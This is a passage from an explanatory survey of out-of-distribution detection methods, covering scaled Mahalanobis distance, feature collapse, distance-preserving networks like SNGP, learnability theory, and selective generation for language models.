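Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested these methods on 44 networks that classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They traced many failures to the length of the feature vectors. Images with short vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they resembled the training data. A plain black image produces little activity in a network, so its vector is often short and its distance small. Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of 17 easy tests with artificial images on one network and 14 on another.

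They fix this by scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the centres and the covariance. Both networks then passed all 17 tests. Scaling also brought the features closer to the normal distribution that the formula assumes.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, added a second signal. A familiar image is usually close to one class centre and far from all the others, so its distances to the centres vary a lot. Their score is

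U(x) = min_c d_c(x) − α Var_c[d_c(x)],

where d_c is the scaled Mahalanobis distance to class c. Suppose there are five classes. An image with distances 2, 10, 10, 10 and 10 has a variance of 10.24, and one with distances 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a variance of 1.44. With α = 0.1, their scores are 0.98 and 1.86, although the distance to the nearest class is the same.

The table gives average miss rates on the same five OOD collections, with 44 networks in one study and three in the other.

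| Method | Müller and Hein | Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 66.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 63.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | not in the main results |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 38.9% | not in the main results |
| Mahalanobis, scaled | 34.9% | 47.4% |
| Mahalanobis, scaled, with variance | not tested | 44.7% |

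Scaled Mahalanobis distance is now the version that new methods need to outperform, and *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses its test procedure as a reference. The variance term adds a smaller improvement. Kim and Yoon chose α using out-of-distribution images from one of the five test collections, which a user facing unknown inputs could not do.

The averages don't show the large gap between near and far OOD images. Kim and Yoon's method missed 59% and 76% of images in the two near collections, and between 16% and 37% in the three far ones. Such a detector can catch many photographs of plants sent to a general classifier, but it will accept most photographs of objects that closely resemble the known classes.

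The choice of network mattered more than the choice of distance. With scaled Mahalanobis distance, the miss rate ranged from 17.7% for the best of the 44 networks to 52.5% for the worst. Accuracy is an unreliable guide for choosing a network. On one near collection, unscaled distance missed 58% of images with a network that was 87.1% accurate on ImageNet, but only 31% with one that was 84.5% accurate.

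Good results on ImageNet also may not carry over to other data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites recent medical and industrial benchmarks on which many detectors' performance varied widely outside the settings their developers had used. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), Mahalanobis distance detected three kinds of disturbance in recordings of brain activity better than methods based on the network's predictions. But it did worse than guessing when a filter had removed the slow waves from a recording. This may be because the filtered recordings, like black images, produced short feature vectors.

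### When a novel input lands on familiar ones

Training keeps the differences between inputs that help with the task and can discard the rest. Feature collapse occurs when a novel input differs from the training data only in what the network discards, so its features coincide with those of familiar inputs.

Suppose a network learns to separate cats from trucks using two measurements, amount of fur and snout length. Fur alone is enough, so training gives snout length no weight, and the network's single feature is 4 × fur.

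| Input | Fur | Snout | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical cat | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| New dog | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The dog is 5 units from the cat in the original measurements but 0 units from it in the feature. Nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis distance all depend only on the feature, so each gives the dog the same score as the cat. Snout length may have varied in the training data, unlike the number of air conditioners in the earlier forest, but it wasn't needed for the training task.

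In their paper on why out-of-distribution detectors answer the wrong questions, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

A distance measure can detect unfamiliar inputs poorly even when the network's features contain the information needed to detect them. As the network for DNA sequences trained longer, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, while the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Ren and colleagues found that relative distance improved over the same period. The features still contained signs of unfamiliar bacteria, but plain distance gave them too little weight.

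Packing each class tightly can help or hurt the detection of novel inputs. Sun and colleagues got better results after training that pulls images of the same class together, because the space between classes became emptier. But *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centre, hurts detection. The effect depends on whether novel inputs stay in the empty space or get pulled in with the familiar ones, and one cannot tell which will happen from the training images alone.

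### Networks that preserve distance

One way to address feature collapse is to stop the network from discarding differences between inputs. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) proposes a method called SNGP, which limits how strongly each hidden layer can stretch or shrink those differences. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

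The limit works in networks whose layers add a correction to their input, h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes any difference between two inputs by at most a fraction a of that difference, with a below 1, then

(1 − a) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a) ‖x − x′‖.

With a = 0.5, the dog that started 5 units from the nearest cat must still be at least 2.5 units away after one layer, so the layer can no longer map both to the same point.

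Unlike an ensemble, SNGP needs only one network and one pass per prediction, and the paper reports that the method's extra calculations add little time. A later paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that uncertainty should reflect both the distance to the training data and the distance to the decision boundary. SNGP's output combines the two, which fits the finding in chemistry that class probability and similarity catch different errors.

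The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten layers with a = 0.5, the smallest possible distance between the dog and the cat is 5 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.005. A trained network may keep them much farther apart, but the formula alone no longer rules out a near-collapse. A smaller a gives a stronger guarantee but restricts what each layer can learn.

Preserving distances between inputs also helps only if those distances reflect differences that matter for the task. In the first example, the network would have to keep the shifted stripes apart from the original, although a good image classifier should ignore the shift. Finally, SNGP changes how the network trains, so a user cannot add it to a network that is already trained. Müller and Hein note that retraining is usually not feasible for networks pretrained on very large datasets, some of which are unpublished.

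### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that a better distance cannot solve the underlying problem. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and detectors based on class probabilities measure whether its label is in doubt. Neither estimates the probability that the input is out of distribution (OOD), which depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar). The training data contain no information about the numerator.

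To estimate how well the features could separate familiar images from OOD ones at best, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both, which no real detector could do. For ImageNet and a near OOD collection, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, even with features from a very large network pre-trained on images from the internet. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot.

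Another experiment measured how much irrelevant features worsen detection. Using only the directions that best separated the known OOD images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so no set of directions chosen in advance would work for all of them.

Class probabilities were unreliable for both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) photographs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their labels are doubtful even though the photographs are familiar. Scores based on label uncertainty separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. OOD photographs of striped textures got confident labels, and detecting them with these scores was close to guessing.

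Modelling the density of the training data doesn't settle what should count as unfamiliar either. Suppose half the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. A perfect model gives each dog breed a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%, so every dog looks 100 times as unfamiliar as every cat. To detect other animals, the designer would have to choose to ignore breed.

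Li and colleagues also reject ensembles and similar measures of a model's uncertainty about its own parameters. They argue that this uncertainty vanishes as training data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. Their experiment supports this argument for a network in which only the final linear layer was uncertain. The argument is less convincing for flexible networks, which can still disagree outside the training data, as the two corrections in the climate example did.

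Showing a network out-of-distribution (OOD) examples during training helps only when the OOD examples it meets later are similar. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an "other" class. It then classified bottles and cans as "other", but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, training a network to be uncertain about a varied set of outliers reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the classes it was trained to recognise.

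Detector builders' best reply is that a signal can be useful without answering the exact question. Scaling the features lowered the average miss rate at the same false alarm rate, without any OOD data, and removed the failures on black images. These gains matter to an operator who would otherwise have no warning. But they don't refute the argument about overlapping features, which predicts the high miss rates on near OOD images.

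Researchers also still disagree about why the methods work. Müller and Hein attribute their improvement to features that fit the normal distribution better. But in another network, Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as they replaced the fitted covariance matrix with a cruder one that described the features less well. A good fit to familiar data is evidently not enough to explain good detection.

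A second reply is to estimate the ratio directly. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for unknown objects in street scenes. They paste objects from other photographs into the training images and train a small classifier to separate the features of pasted pixels from those of ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each,

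p(x | pasted) / p(x | ordinary) = P(pasted | x) / P(ordinary | x),

so the classifier's probabilities give the ratio without a separate model of either density. Their method also reports how uncertain the ratio is, because the pasted objects are only stand-ins for real ones. Over five benchmarks, its average false positive rate was 2.5%, the lowest of the methods compared. The approach suits roads, where developers can guess roughly what an unexpected object looks like. It remains exposed to the problem with the hamsters if a real obstacle differs from everything they pasted in.

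### When detection can be learned at all

Learning theory shows more generally that no method can always find the best rule for detecting OOD inputs from familiar data alone. Suppose a detector is trained on photographs of one class, 10% of which are blurred, and half of the photographs it later receives are OOD. Sharp familiar photographs are easy to tell from sharp OOD ones, but all blurred photographs look the same. If no OOD photograph is blurred, the best rule accepts blurred photographs. If every OOD photograph is blurred, the best rule rejects them, which loses 10% of the familiar photographs but catches every OOD one. The training data are identical in both cases, so no method can use them to tell which rule is better.

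*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses a condition that expresses this. For detection to be learnable, every possible mix of familiar and OOD inputs must satisfy

min R = (1 − π) min R_in + π min R_out,

where π is the share of OOD inputs, R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs, R_out is the error rate on OOD inputs and R is the overall error rate. In other words, a single rule must be able to do as well on both groups as separate rules could do on each. Accepting everything makes R_in zero, and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is 0 in the example. When every OOD photograph is blurred, the smallest overall error is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the condition fails.

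If familiar and OOD inputs never overlap, detection can be learnable. With one known class and a finite number of possible inputs, a theorem in the paper requires the set of rules available to the detector to include every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. This is little help in practice, because the number of possible inputs is usually enormous. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. With every rule available, the training data provides no basis for grouping a new photograph of a cat with the old ones. A practical detector has to assume that similar inputs belong together, and the choice of distance is such an assumption.

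Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that part of the pessimism comes from a strict definition. Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that suffices for every problem of a given type. If the required sample size can vary between problems, several cases that are unlearnable under the strict definition become learnable, and they give algorithms for these cases. A user with a fixed training set may still be unable to tell whether it is large enough for the OOD inputs that will arrive.

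### Withholding generated text

The same distances work on text once a language model has turned it into a vector, or embedding. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) lists the formula of Lee and colleagues among its methods for sentences. In the 2021 paper on relative distance, the task was to recognise requests that a digital assistant does not support. With features from BERT, an early language model, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.75 and relative distance 0.92. After BERT was fine-tuned on the supported requests, both reached about 0.98.

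Models that write text need a different test, because a summary or translation has no single label that is right or wrong. Each word also depends on the words before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, present a detector for summarisation and translation and use it for selective generation, which means returning the outputs likely to be good and withholding the others. A detector based on embeddings can do this in three steps:

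1. Average the model's internal vectors over all the words of the document to get one embedding.
2. Measure its distance to the embeddings of the documents used for fine-tuning, and subtract its distance to a broad sample of other text.
3. Return the summary only if the result is below a threshold.

The detector can score the generated summary in the same way, which may reveal a strange summary of an ordinary document. The researchers report that withholding text based on these scores removes low-quality outputs under realistic shifts.

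Uncertainty about labels is a poor signal on text too. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, scores based on its class probabilities failed to flag 95 to 96% of sentence pairs from image captions and 83 to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. Missing the caption pairs may be harmless, because they use the same three labels and BART may well judge them correctly, but the Wikipedia pairs belong to a different task, so missing them is more serious. BERT and BART are far smaller than current language models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the same scores would work on them.

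### A reference set without the training text

All of these scores compare a new input with the training data, but the text used to train a large language model is vast and usually unpublished. Users therefore tend to compare new inputs with the fine-tuning examples, the only training data they have. The score then measures how much an input differs from those examples, not from everything the model has learned.

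If a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 news articles and their summaries, a detector that measures distance from those articles will flag a legal contract because it is far from all of them. It does so even if the pre-training data included millions of contracts and the model summarises them well. A document in a rare language can be equally far from the news articles, and in that case the flag may be fully justified.

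Subtracting the distance to a broad sample of public text helps only partly, because the sample stands in for the unpublished training text and nobody outside the developer can check how well the two match. If the sample contains many contracts and the training text contained few, the relative distance will be wrong for contracts.

Image benchmarks have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that detection on a near-OOD collection improved sharply for networks pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. That version contained the collection's images, so the networks had already trained on images the benchmark counted as unfamiliar. More than half of the 44 networks in Müller and Hein's comparison had also trained on a larger collection before ImageNet, so similar overlaps may have improved some of their results.

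A developer could help without releasing the training text, because Mahalanobis distance needs only a centre and a covariance matrix. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at 4 bytes per entry. Nearest-neighbour distance to a billion documents would require about 16 terabytes of embeddings, which might reveal something about the documents. A single centre would hide the gaps between kinds of text, as it did with summer and winter days, but publishing a separate centre for each kind would reduce this problem and add little data.
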